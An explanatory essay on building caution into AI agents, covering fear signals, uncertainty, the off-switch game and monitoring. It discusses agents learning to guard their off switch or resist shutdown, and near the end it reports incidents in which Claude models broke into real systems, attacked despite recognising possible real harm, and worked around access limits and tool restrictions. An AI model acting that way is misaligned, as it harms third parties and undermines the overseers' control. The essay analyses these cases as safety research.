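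Their agent has to reach a goal along a simulated sidewalk. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no signal that the street is bad. Before training the agent, the researchers gave a memory network 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the danger and 38 in which it did not. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with the stored sequences. If the views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold, the agent received a penalty. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, each lasting at most 150 steps.

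| Agent | Steps per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 | 0.000 |

With a low or medium threshold, the agents learned to last longer than the agent without fear, without having to enter the street. But they almost never reached the goal. A method that started from a known good policy averaged a task reward of 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues compare the agent with the lowest threshold to a person with generalized anxiety disorder, who treats harmless features of a situation as signs of danger. At the highest threshold, the agent found the goal more often but did not last as long as the agent without fear.

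The version based on single images failed in a different way. It penalized the agent slightly at every moment, wherever the agent stood. Because moving elsewhere could not reduce this constant fear, the best policy was to end the episode quickly, which the agent did by going into the street.

### Fear as a reason to hand over control

Another way to avoid the first disaster is to let a more competent driver take over before it happens. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, published in August, describe a system called SAGE that does this. A world model predicts what will follow from the action the car is about to take, and the system computes

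fear = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. The car hands over control when fear exceeds a threshold, which falls as the world model's recent prediction error rises:

threshold = highest threshold − scaled prediction error × (highest threshold − lowest threshold)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the predicted chance of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.6, fear is 0.4. On a familiar street, with a scaled error of 0.1, the threshold is 0.74, so the car keeps driving. On a strange street, with a scaled error of 0.8, the threshold is 0.32, which is below the fear level, so the expert takes over. Hu and colleagues call the prediction error "curiosity", but unlike the curiosity bonuses described earlier, it makes the car more cautious.

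The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. SAGE records what the expert does and learns to imitate it, giving more weight to actions that it estimates were much better than its own. When the researchers switched the car to a new route after 1,000 episodes, its fear rose and the expert took over more often. Takeovers then declined as the car learned the route.

In 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic but altered to make other vehicles behave dangerously, SAGE collided 13.2% of the time. An earlier fear-based system, FNI-RL, collided 29.0% of the time, and a standard reinforcement learning agent 43.8%. SAGE drove only about 5% slower than the standard agent. However, only SAGE had learned from an expert's demonstrations, so some of the improvement may have come from those rather than from fear.

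Tests on a small wheeled robot are a fairer comparison. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses, while the best competing method, which also learned from an expert's interventions, reached it in 70. On one course, the expert typically stopped abruptly when an obstacle crossed its path, but SAGE eventually found a way to pass behind it. SAGE's initial caution evidently did not prevent it from improving on the expert.

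Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual. The car's fear could also rise in a harmless but unpredictable scene, because the uncertainty term averages the spread of outcomes that each of several models predicts. That spread reflects chance as well as lack of knowledge. Disagreement among the models would better measure epistemic uncertainty.

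*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) uses nearly the same fear formula to choose between two driving policies. Fear feeds into one running signal, named after norepinephrine, and calm feeds into another, named after serotonin. While the calm signal is stronger, a long-term policy weighs reward against predicted danger. When the fear signal is stronger, an emergency policy takes over, with limits on steering and braking that depend on the nearest threatening vehicles. This resembles a two-step version of the escalating responses in predatory imminence theory.

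Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD only in simulation. In the hardest single intersection, it succeeded in 97.11% of episodes, against 96.67% for the best rival, a difference of two episodes in 450 (three rounds of 150). It also finished sooner, in 28.1 seconds against 31.6. In a somewhat easier intersection, removing the imagined futures it uses to choose a policy lowered success only from 97.56% to 96.00%, but lengthened the trip from 22.3 to 28.6 seconds. Fear seems to have shortened trips more than it improved safety. Rong and colleagues describe the car's driving as somewhat aggressive, and it kept less distance from other vehicles than several rivals did.

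### Artificial phobias

Learned fear can spread to things that were never dangerous. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives the example of an agent that associates red with fire and then treats a red car as a threat. Intrinsic fear can lead to the same mistake, because it labels everything in the last few moments before a disaster as dangerous, including things that just happened to be there. A wider fear radius gives an earlier warning but also labels more harmless states as dangerous.

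Howard produced such errors, which he calls phobias, in a simulated agent that searches for food on a grid of 100 cells. When the agent eats poisonous food or finds little to eat, it leaves a trail of bad memories on the map, which raise the cost it calculates for crossing the marked cells. In one run, it took 12 moves to reach food 10 moves away, and bad memories made up about 40% of the route's calculated cost. In another, it passed up food four moves away for food five moves away. It could see the whole map both times, so a lack of information about the route does not explain the detours.

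These detours are small and come from a very simple simulation. They show that phobias can arise in a planner that works as designed, but not how common or harmful they would be in a real robot. A delivery robot might lose a minute to such a detour, while a rescue robot that avoided every smoky corridor would be useless. Howard notes that a failed plan can lead an agent to avoid similar plans that would have worked, and thinks designers should deliberately have the agent try those plans again. He also proposes breeding artificial worlds that provoke an agent's worst behavior, so that engineers can find its phobias before deployment.

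### A fear that learning cannot change

One way to keep fear from being lost or distorted by experience is to build it in. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In LeCun's design, an agent uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a predicted state has two parts:

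cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost

The critic learns from experience, but the intrinsic cost is fixed. LeCun likens it to the amygdala and wants learning to leave it unchanged, so that the agent's basic drives cannot drift. In principle, the design answers both parts of the case for fear. The agent cannot forget a cost that training never changes, and it can avoid a harm it has never experienced if its world model predicts that harm. Such predictions are difficult because a world model is least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

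In later lectures, LeCun has presented some of these fixed costs as guardrails, which the agent must satisfy whatever task a person gives it. For example, a guardrail might prevent a household robot from moving a blade quickly near a person. LeCun argues that because the agent acts only by searching for low-cost plans, it could not bypass a guardrail the way a chatbot can bypass the limits its training was meant to teach.

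The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would produce the motives its designers want. Suppose a designer wants an agent to care about people's well-being. The fixed code has to detect well-being in the agent's predictions, but the agent learns its concepts only after the designer has written the code. A simple substitute, such as counting smiles, would reward the agent for producing smiles by any means. The learned critic may also generalize from the fixed cost in ways the designer did not foresee.

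LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that engineers will refine objectives step by step, much as they made jet engines reliable, starting with systems too weak to do much damage. That plan is reasonable when failures are small and visible, but less reassuring for an agent capable enough to hide a failure or make the first one irreversible.

Byrnes's objection applies much more strongly to good motives in general than to fear of particular harms. Engineers can measure a collision or the force on a human hand without defining well-being, and the driving systems already use such penalties. But a guardrail based on sensor measurements misses every harm the sensors do not register, such as a humiliating message or a leaked secret.

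### A penalty for harm and a wish to survive

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio go further than adding a penalty. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they argue that today's robots have nothing at stake. A living thing must maintain homeostasis, keeping its temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, or it dies. In their view, feelings tell an animal how well it is doing this and so give it reasons to care about what it perceives. They propose building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors, so that a robot could register how badly it is damaged and act to protect itself. They argue that such a robot might also behave more intelligently and flexibly.

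A vulnerable body could make a robot more cautious by supplying warnings that no designer had thought to list. An unfamiliar surface that began to tear the robot's skin, for example, would matter to it at once. But these warnings concern only harm to the robot, which could crush someone's hand without damaging itself, so Man and Damasio also want such robots to have empathy. Their argument is theoretical, and the driving systems offer some evidence that a real stake isn't necessary, since a simulated car with no physical body still learned to avoid collisions.

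A penalty for predicted harm is different from a wish to survive, though the word "fear" covers both. In the formula for intrinsic fear, the difference depends entirely on what the designer labels a catastrophe. Suppose a warehouse robot has a fear factor of 10, and a person reaches for its off switch. If the label is "injures a person", the predicted chance of catastrophe is close to zero, and the robot loses almost nothing by letting the person continue. If the label is "stops operating", the chance might be 0.9, so the robot loses 9 points of value (10 × 0.9) whenever someone reaches for the switch, and it learns to keep people away.

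Some experiments have made the agent's own ending the thing to fear. Lipton and colleagues counted lost lives as catastrophes in Atari games, and Sanchez and colleagues taught their agent to avoid the end of an episode. SAGE instead penalizes events such as collisions and leaving the road, so its fear signal gives it no direct reason to avoid being parked. A designer can therefore give an agent a fear of harmful events without a fear of shutdown, although an agent that earns reward only while it runs may still have an indirect reason to avoid shutdown.

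## The case for caution without any stake of the agent's own

An animal hesitates in front of a strange object because the object might kill it. It notices that it does not know something, holds back and finds out. A machine could do the same because it is uncertain how its actions will affect people, even if it has nothing at stake itself.

Supporters of this approach can argue that giving an agent a stake of its own would make it careful about the wrong things. For example, a warehouse robot might guard its off switch because it fears being stopped. An agent that is unsure what is good for people has a reason to avoid harming them and, under some conditions, a reason to let them stop it.

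### Planning for the worse guesses

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to build an agent that works out when to be careful without a designer's list of safe actions. In their main task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven options. Ten name a digit, earning 1 point if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh always earns 0.25, so it works like asking for help. The agent trains on 60,000 digits and then sees something new, such as a picture of a boot.

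An agent that can either name a digit or ask for help should ask for help when it is shown a picture of clothing. But a single neural network that had learned to predict the rewards, and chose the option with the highest prediction, asked for help with fewer than 2% of clothing pictures, because it nearly always predicted a high reward for at least one of the ten digits.

The cautious agent keeps many possible reward functions instead of one:

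1. The researchers train 2,000 networks on the same digits, each from a different random starting point. The networks agree about digits, but the training does not determine what they predict for a boot, so there they disagree.
2. The program draws 20 of the networks at random.
3. It finds the one under which the agent's current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under that one.
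4. It repeats this 100 times with fresh draws.

The result is close to maximizing conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst twentieth of the reward functions. Suppose four networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for calling the boot an 8, and all four predict 0.25 for asking for help. Calling it an 8 has the higher average, 0.4, but its worst case is 0, so the cautious agent asks for help.

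The table shows how often each agent asked.

| Images | Best-guess agent | Cautious agent, planning for one image at a time | Cautious agent, one plan for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Almost never | 2% | Almost never |
| Clothing | About 2% | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% | 6% |

The cautious agent still named at least 96% of the familiar digits correctly. The letters it did not ask for help with usually resembled digits, as "o" resembles 0. It was much less cautious when it had to make one plan for thousands of images, probably because a network whose estimates are pessimistic for one image is optimistic for another, and the differences average out.

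In a second task, the agent drives along a simulated two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It earns a point for each space it moves forward and loses points for entering a ditch or hitting an obstacle, with a larger loss at higher speed. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, the best-guess agent almost always kept driving at full speed, because driving fast on the road had always earned points. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks had generalized from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road, and the agents planned for the possibility that those networks were right.

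These worlds are very small, and the method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change them and is uncertain only about which results are good. A robot on an unfamiliar staircase is mostly uncertain about what will happen, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect that kind of uncertainty to make the computation much harder.

### An agent that respects precedent

A more ambitious proposal also covers uncertainty about what will happen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that weighs many possible models of the world by how well they fit its experience. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

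Suppose the agent is deciding whether to open an unfamiliar valve, and that leaving it closed is worth 0.5. The agent gives 72% probability to a model that predicts opening it is worth 0.9, and 24% to a model that predicts 0.1. An agent that goes by the average opens the valve. If β is 0.95, the agent has to include both models, so the worst case for opening is 0.1, which is below 0.5, and the agent leaves the valve closed. If β is 0.7, it considers only the first model and opens the valve.

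An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent asks the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every option has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls toward zero.

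Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) ÷ initial weight of the "doom" model

The doom model matches the real world exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience before the event therefore cannot count against this model. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the doom model, the worst case for causing the event is always zero reward, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it.

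The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The real world must be among the models the agent considers, and a program within the agent's limits must be able to detect the event. The mentor must be trustworthy, since the guarantee does not cover anything the mentor does. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once a disaster has happened, the agent can avoid a repeat only by learning from the first one.

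Nobody could run the full agent, because it would have to track too many models. The required β can also be very close to 1. If the doom model starts with a weight of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the weights of both the true model and the doom model.

The theorem also bears on self-preservation. If an agent has never disabled its off switch, doing so would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never do it. But that protection comes from a general reluctance to do new things, and it gives the agent no reason to want the switch to work.

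### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out conditions under which an agent with no stake of its own would have a reason to be cautious. Even an agent with no survival instinct may resist shutdown, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. The paper therefore considers a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

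Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot does best by deferring to the person. Being switched off is no loss by the robot's own standard, because it learns that the action would have been bad. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

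The next table shows how much better deferring is than the best alternative as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good. The error rate is the chance that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad.

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting at once | Benefit of deferring, no errors | Benefit, 10% errors | Benefit, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.0 | +6.0 | +4.6 | +3.2 |
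| 0.90 | +7.0 | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.99 | +9.7 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| 1.00 | +10.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Deferring to a person who judges perfectly never hurts, but the benefit disappears as the robot becomes certain. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot does better to ignore them once it is about 95% sure. A negative number in any of the three benefit columns means the robot has an incentive to disable its off switch.

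Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

benefit of deferring = variance × responsiveness − size of expected value × chance of being overruled

Variance measures the robot's uncertainty. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. A person who decides almost at random has low responsiveness, so the second term dominates. Sometimes that is the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

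*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar result when the person first communicates a preference and the robot interprets it. If the person is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

The off-switch game has one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, use those sources to learn what people want, and then decide for itself. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives a robot a reason to accept correction only as long as asking them is the best way to reduce that uncertainty.

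### Prediction without goals

One way to avoid these incentives is to build the uncertainty into a system that pursues no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another weighs the competing theories to answer questions with probabilities. They cite experiments in which AI agents have pursued goals such as self-preservation, and argue that understanding the world is safer than acting in it.

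The Scientist AI could make other agents cautious by checking the actions they propose. It would estimate the chance that an action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. Suppose an agent wants to delete an unfamiliar folder. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the folder holds temporary files, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. The other is that the payroll system uses it, in which case the chance is 50%. The overall risk is

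0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

With a limit of 1%, the system blocks the deletion. A checker that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it. The Scientist AI could also help settle which theory is right, since Bengio and colleagues intend it to design experiments.

A predictor can still influence the world, for example when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues propose that it answer as if it did not exist or could not affect anything, and that its training objective not depend on what happens in the real world. They expect more computing power to make it safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to that objective.

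This is a research plan, and much depends on whether a system can predict the world very well without acquiring goals. The checker also doesn't change the agent's goals, so an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions may eventually find one whose harm the checker underestimates.

### A rule to fail the task

Developers can also require caution directly. In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft intends to guide its model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,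 Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026).

Suppose a model needs a file it has no permission to open and finds a colleague's password in a shared folder. If completing the task were its only goal, it would use the password. Under the draft, it should instead report that it could not finish the task.

Such a rule would apply even when the model is 99% sure it is right, a level of confidence that gives it a reason to override a fallible person in the off-switch game. But a rule only helps if somebody has written one that fits the situation, whereas uncertainty can make an agent careful in situations that nobody foresaw, so the two would work better together. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

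### Worst cases that stall the agent

An agent that plans for the worst may do nothing useful, since almost any action could end badly. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a milder version of the problem in simulations, where a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

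The usual way to make such an agent less cautious is to limit which bad cases it considers. Mohammedalamen and colleagues can have their agent plan for the worst five of ten reward functions instead of the worst one of 20. Cohen and Hutter can lower β, which controls their agent's pessimism, and the agent can call its mentor when it is stuck. Their agent can also outperform its mentor despite its pessimism. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

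This reply is only partly convincing. A lower β weakens the safety guarantee, and a β as high as 0.99999999 makes the agent take very improbable disasters seriously. It would then call its mentor often. Cohen and Hutter prove only that the calls eventually become rare, without saying how long that takes, which matters to a company that bought the agent to save staff time.

### Confidence in the wrong places

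All these proposals also depend on the agent recognizing when it is uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent failed at this when they trained its networks on only 1% of the digits and added noise to the rewards. With so little data, the networks had not learned that asking for help reliably gave a reward of 0.25, so asking looked no safer than guessing. The agent had to know one option well in order to be cautious about the others. Newly caught damselfish, by contrast, feared unfamiliar smells before they had learned much about the reef, which suggests that an agent would also need a hazard prior.

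Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. The cautious agent did not ask about an "o" because its networks all classified it as a zero. This did no harm in the experiment, but the same mistake could be dangerous on a control panel where "O" means "open".

Bengio and colleagues would train their system to estimate how much to trust its own answers. These estimates should help with familiar kinds of error, but they are harder to check in situations unlike any in the training data, where caution matters most. Fear-based agents have the same problem, because they too need a model that recognizes danger. A fixed rule against certain actions relies less on the agent's confidence, so it is worth keeping one as a backup.

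### Whether all ignorance looks alike

An agent cannot judge what is worth worrying about from its uncertainty alone. A household robot may be equally unsure whether a guest prefers tea and whether a bottle contains bleach. An animal can more easily tell such cases apart because some mistakes hurt it. Someone who favors giving machines a stake in outcomes could argue that an agent without one will ask about either everything or nothing.

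Mohammedalamen and colleagues partly agree. They warn that planning for uncertainty produces caution only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. Their driving agents slowed down because they had learned from the ditches that they lose points for hitting an obstacle. Without that experience, their networks would have had no bad outcome to generalize to the road.

A cautious agent needs stakes, but they can be other people's. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the action might leave the person 20 points worse off, and its calculation does not include its own survival. A household robot that rates poisoning as far worse than an unwanted cup of tea will check the bottle before using it. It is harder to make the robot cautious about a harm that nobody has rated, such as the harm from a new chemical that it does not know is poisonous.

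Cohen and Hutter's agent can avoid such harms, but only by treating all unprecedented events alike, so it is as reluctant to be the first to cure a disease as to cause one. It depends on its mentor to distinguish good new events from harmful ones. Once the mentor has done something new without harm, the agent has a precedent and can learn to do it too.

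## Whether artificial agents lack caution, and what restores it

People who argue for giving agents fear or uncertainty assume that agents are not cautious enough. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared agents with animals directly by having mice and simulated agents cross the same kind of arena while a robot hunted them. The agents reached the goal nearly as often as the mice, but they never waited before setting out.

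### Mice and agents in the same arena

The arena was a hexagon 2.75 meters across, with obstacles that blocked the view. Eight thirsty mice crossed it for water in repeated 30-minute sessions. The robot started each run out of the mouse's sight. Whenever the robot saw the mouse, it drove to where it had last seen the mouse. Otherwise, it drove to a random spot outside its own view. If it came within 27.5 cm of the mouse, it released a blast of air.

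The simulated agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal uncaught and lost 1 point if the robot caught it. It chose an action every quarter of a second, could stay where it was, and saw the robot only when no obstacle was in the way. It used TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning method that trains a world model and uses it to plan a few steps ahead.

| | Mice | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal uncaught | 86% | About 80% |
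| Began by waiting | 27.7% | 0% |
| Followed the walls | About 70% | 0% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Average length of a run | 14.0 steps | 7.1 steps |

Han and colleagues classified a run as starting with a wait if the mouse or agent moved less than 27.5 cm in the first 1.5 seconds. The mice avoided the robot after a single air blast, whereas the agents typically needed several. Two other common reinforcement learning methods produced equally reckless agents after enough training.

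The mice and the agents were both in a familiar place, since the mice ran several sessions a day and the agents trained for 100,000 steps, but the robot's location was unknown to them. The mice's waiting is therefore closer to the vigilance of an animal that expects a predator than to neophobia.

It is also unclear whether the agent should have waited. Its training discounted future rewards by 0.5% per step, so taking as long as a mouse would have lowered the value of the reward by only about 3%. Turning a capture into a success was worth 2 points, so waiting would have been worthwhile if it had prevented one or two captures in every 100 runs. Waiting may not have helped even that much in the simulation, in which case the agent was right to hurry, or it may have helped and the agent failed to learn this. The mice's slightly higher success rate does not show which is true, because mice and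 agents differ in many other ways. Animals may also wait for no benefit, as people did in Bach's token game.

### Three attempts to make the agent wait

Han and colleagues first changed how the agent learned from its stored experiences. They filled half of each training batch with bad experiences, the proportion that worked best in short trials, and multiplied the penalties in them by 200. In longer experiments, they relied mainly on the larger penalties. The method resembles intrinsic fear, which also keeps an agent learning from its disasters. The agent began to follow walls and use more of the arena, but it still did not wait at the entrance.

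Han and colleagues then tried penalizing surprise. The agent lost points in proportion to its world model's prediction error, the reverse of a curiosity bonus. Its routes hardly changed, and it did not wait. When they combined this penalty with magnified bad experiences, it seemed to cancel the effect of the magnification. They think the penalty failed because it applied equally to every surprise, including the surprise of moving from danger to safety.

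The attempt that succeeded penalized situations in which the agent's options differed greatly in value. During training, the agent's estimate of an action's value moved toward this target:

target = reward + γ × (value of the next action − α × variance of the values of all available actions)

The discount γ was 0.995, and α set the strength of the penalty. The researchers had noticed that the variance rose sharply when the robot appeared or approached, presumably because some moves then led to capture and others to escape. Subtracting the variance makes such situations look worse, so the agent is slower to enter them.

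Suppose stepping into the arena leads to a situation with value 0.70 and variance 1, while waiting leads to one with value 0.65 and variance 0.1. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the discount, which would hardly change them.

| α | Target for stepping in | Target for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Step in |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.645 | Step in |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Wait |
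| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Wait |

Han and colleagues set α at 0.1 for one agent and 0.2 for another, and kept the magnified penalties. The agents waited in 32.4% of runs, slightly more often than the mice did. Their runs averaged 13.9 steps, almost the same as the mice's. The overlap between where the agents and the mice went rose from 20.9% to 86.1%, although the agents still used the middle of the arena more.

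The overlap figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts only whether mice and agents both visited a place, not how often or in what order. The researchers also collected runs from both agents for the comparison with mice, and two agents that take different routes cover more ground than either one alone. Han and colleagues warn that averaging several training runs can make poor explorers look thorough.

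### Whether uncertainty made the difference

Han and colleagues do not show whether uncertainty can restore hesitation without fear. Their agent waited only after they added the variance penalty, but it still had the magnified penalties, and they report no results for the variance penalty alone.

The two changes probably interact. If values range from −1 to 1, their variance cannot exceed 1, so with an α of 0.2 the variance penalty is at most 0.2 points. Multiplying the penalties for harm by 200 lets values fall to about −200, and variance grows with the square of the differences between values. Han and colleagues capped the variance at 1,000 to keep training stable, which suggests the values had become very large. At that cap, the agent would lose 100 or 200 points in a game whose reward is 1. Much of the variance penalty's effect may therefore have come from the magnified harm.

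Variance across actions is also different from ignorance. In the next table, an agent can go left or right, and two networks estimate the value of each move.

| Situation | Network A (left, right) | Network B (left, right) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is in plain view on the left | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 1 |
| The networks disagree about whether the robot is near | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| The place is unfamiliar, but the networks guess alike | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

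Han and colleagues computed the variance over 400 sampled actions and five networks together, so their penalty mixes disagreement among the networks with differences between the actions, which mostly indicate how much the choice matters. When the robot is in plain view, the agent knows exactly what to do, yet the variance is as high as when the networks disagree. The variance is zero in the unfamiliar place, even though the agent is guessing there. Han and colleagues could have isolated epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the five networks disagreed about the same action.

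The surprise penalty depended more directly on what the agent had failed to predict, but it did not make the agent wait. This is some evidence against the uncertainty explanation. However, Mohammedalamen and colleagues made their agent cautious by having it plan for the worst when uncertain, which is different from penalizing surprise.

The designers also chose to make the reward and the penalty equal, because a drink of water and a blast of air are both mild. In the wild, a mouse that misjudges a predator dies. Han and colleagues suggest that standard agents are reckless partly because nothing irreversible can happen to them. The equal reward and penalty may explain some of the recklessness, but a harsher penalty was evidently not enough to make the agent wait.

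Most importantly, Han and colleagues give no capture rate for the agent that waited, so it is unclear whether it was safer or only more like a mouse. An agent that paused at random in 30% of its runs would match the mice's waiting just as well. Caution also emerged only under particular settings. A higher α could make the agent too cautious and a lower one could make it reckless, and the researchers compared only the best-performing version of each agent. They call the method a proof of concept. A more informative experiment would train agents with neither change, with each change alone and with both, and report how often the robot caught each agent.

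An agent can also learn to wait from examples. Han and colleagues trained several programs on recordings of the mice. Copying the mice's actions did not solve the task. Two more sophisticated methods reproduced the mice's routes but not their waiting, while implicit Q-learning reproduced both without a separate fear signal or measure of uncertainty. But a program trained this way will tend to hesitate where mice hesitate, whether or not those places are dangerous for it.

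### Cautious words, reckless actions

Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4 control the simulated mouse. At each step, the language model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, then gave one move and a one-line explanation. It set off at once, though it described its movement as cautious, and tried to evade the robot predator only after it came into view. The researchers ran few trials because of the cost. The sample answer in their instructions mentioned keeping away from the predator, so the model's cautious wording may have come from there. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, so the trials are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

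A much newer model has shown a similar gap between words and actions in a very different setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. When Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

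The people with hippocampal damage in the sleeping-predator game showed a similar gap between judging a danger and holding back. In both cases, recognizing a danger was not enough, because the estimate of danger also has to affect the choice of action.

Some models did stop. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one stopped after it detected that its surroundings did not fit the exercise. This resembles a mismatch signal that halts an action, but one case cannot show how reliably this happens.

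Recklessness also varies between models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of tests where evaluators supplied the beginning of its response, compared with 40 to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators designed these tests to make destructive behavior more likely than in ordinary use, where even the lower rate would be alarming.

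### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe behavior in more ordinary tasks. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

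Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Microsoft's draft code would require a model to fail the task at that point.

A hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute had more serious results. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models were off.

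These cases are weak evidence that Claude lacks caution toward unfamiliar things. Fees and missing tokens are common obstacles, and a model that works around one may understand it well. The problem is that the model treats a limit as part of the problem it has to solve. Testing may encourage this, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* suggests that cybersecurity evaluations favor models that persist and work around obstacles.

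Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions, specifying the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access, might also have prevented some of the failures in its October report. In the earlier exercises, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation. An agent that believed this would have had a hazard prior near zero, so it would have had no reason to pause before breaking into a company it thought was simulated. The instructions do not excuse Mythos 5's attack in the edited transcript, because the model acknowledged there that the harm might be real.

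Anthropic responded partly by building an external program that monitors for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the checker that Bengio and colleagues propose, this protects others without requiring the model to be cautious itself. But because the task ends, the model cannot investigate and continue safely, as an animal would after a pause.

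### Cars in a closed construction zone

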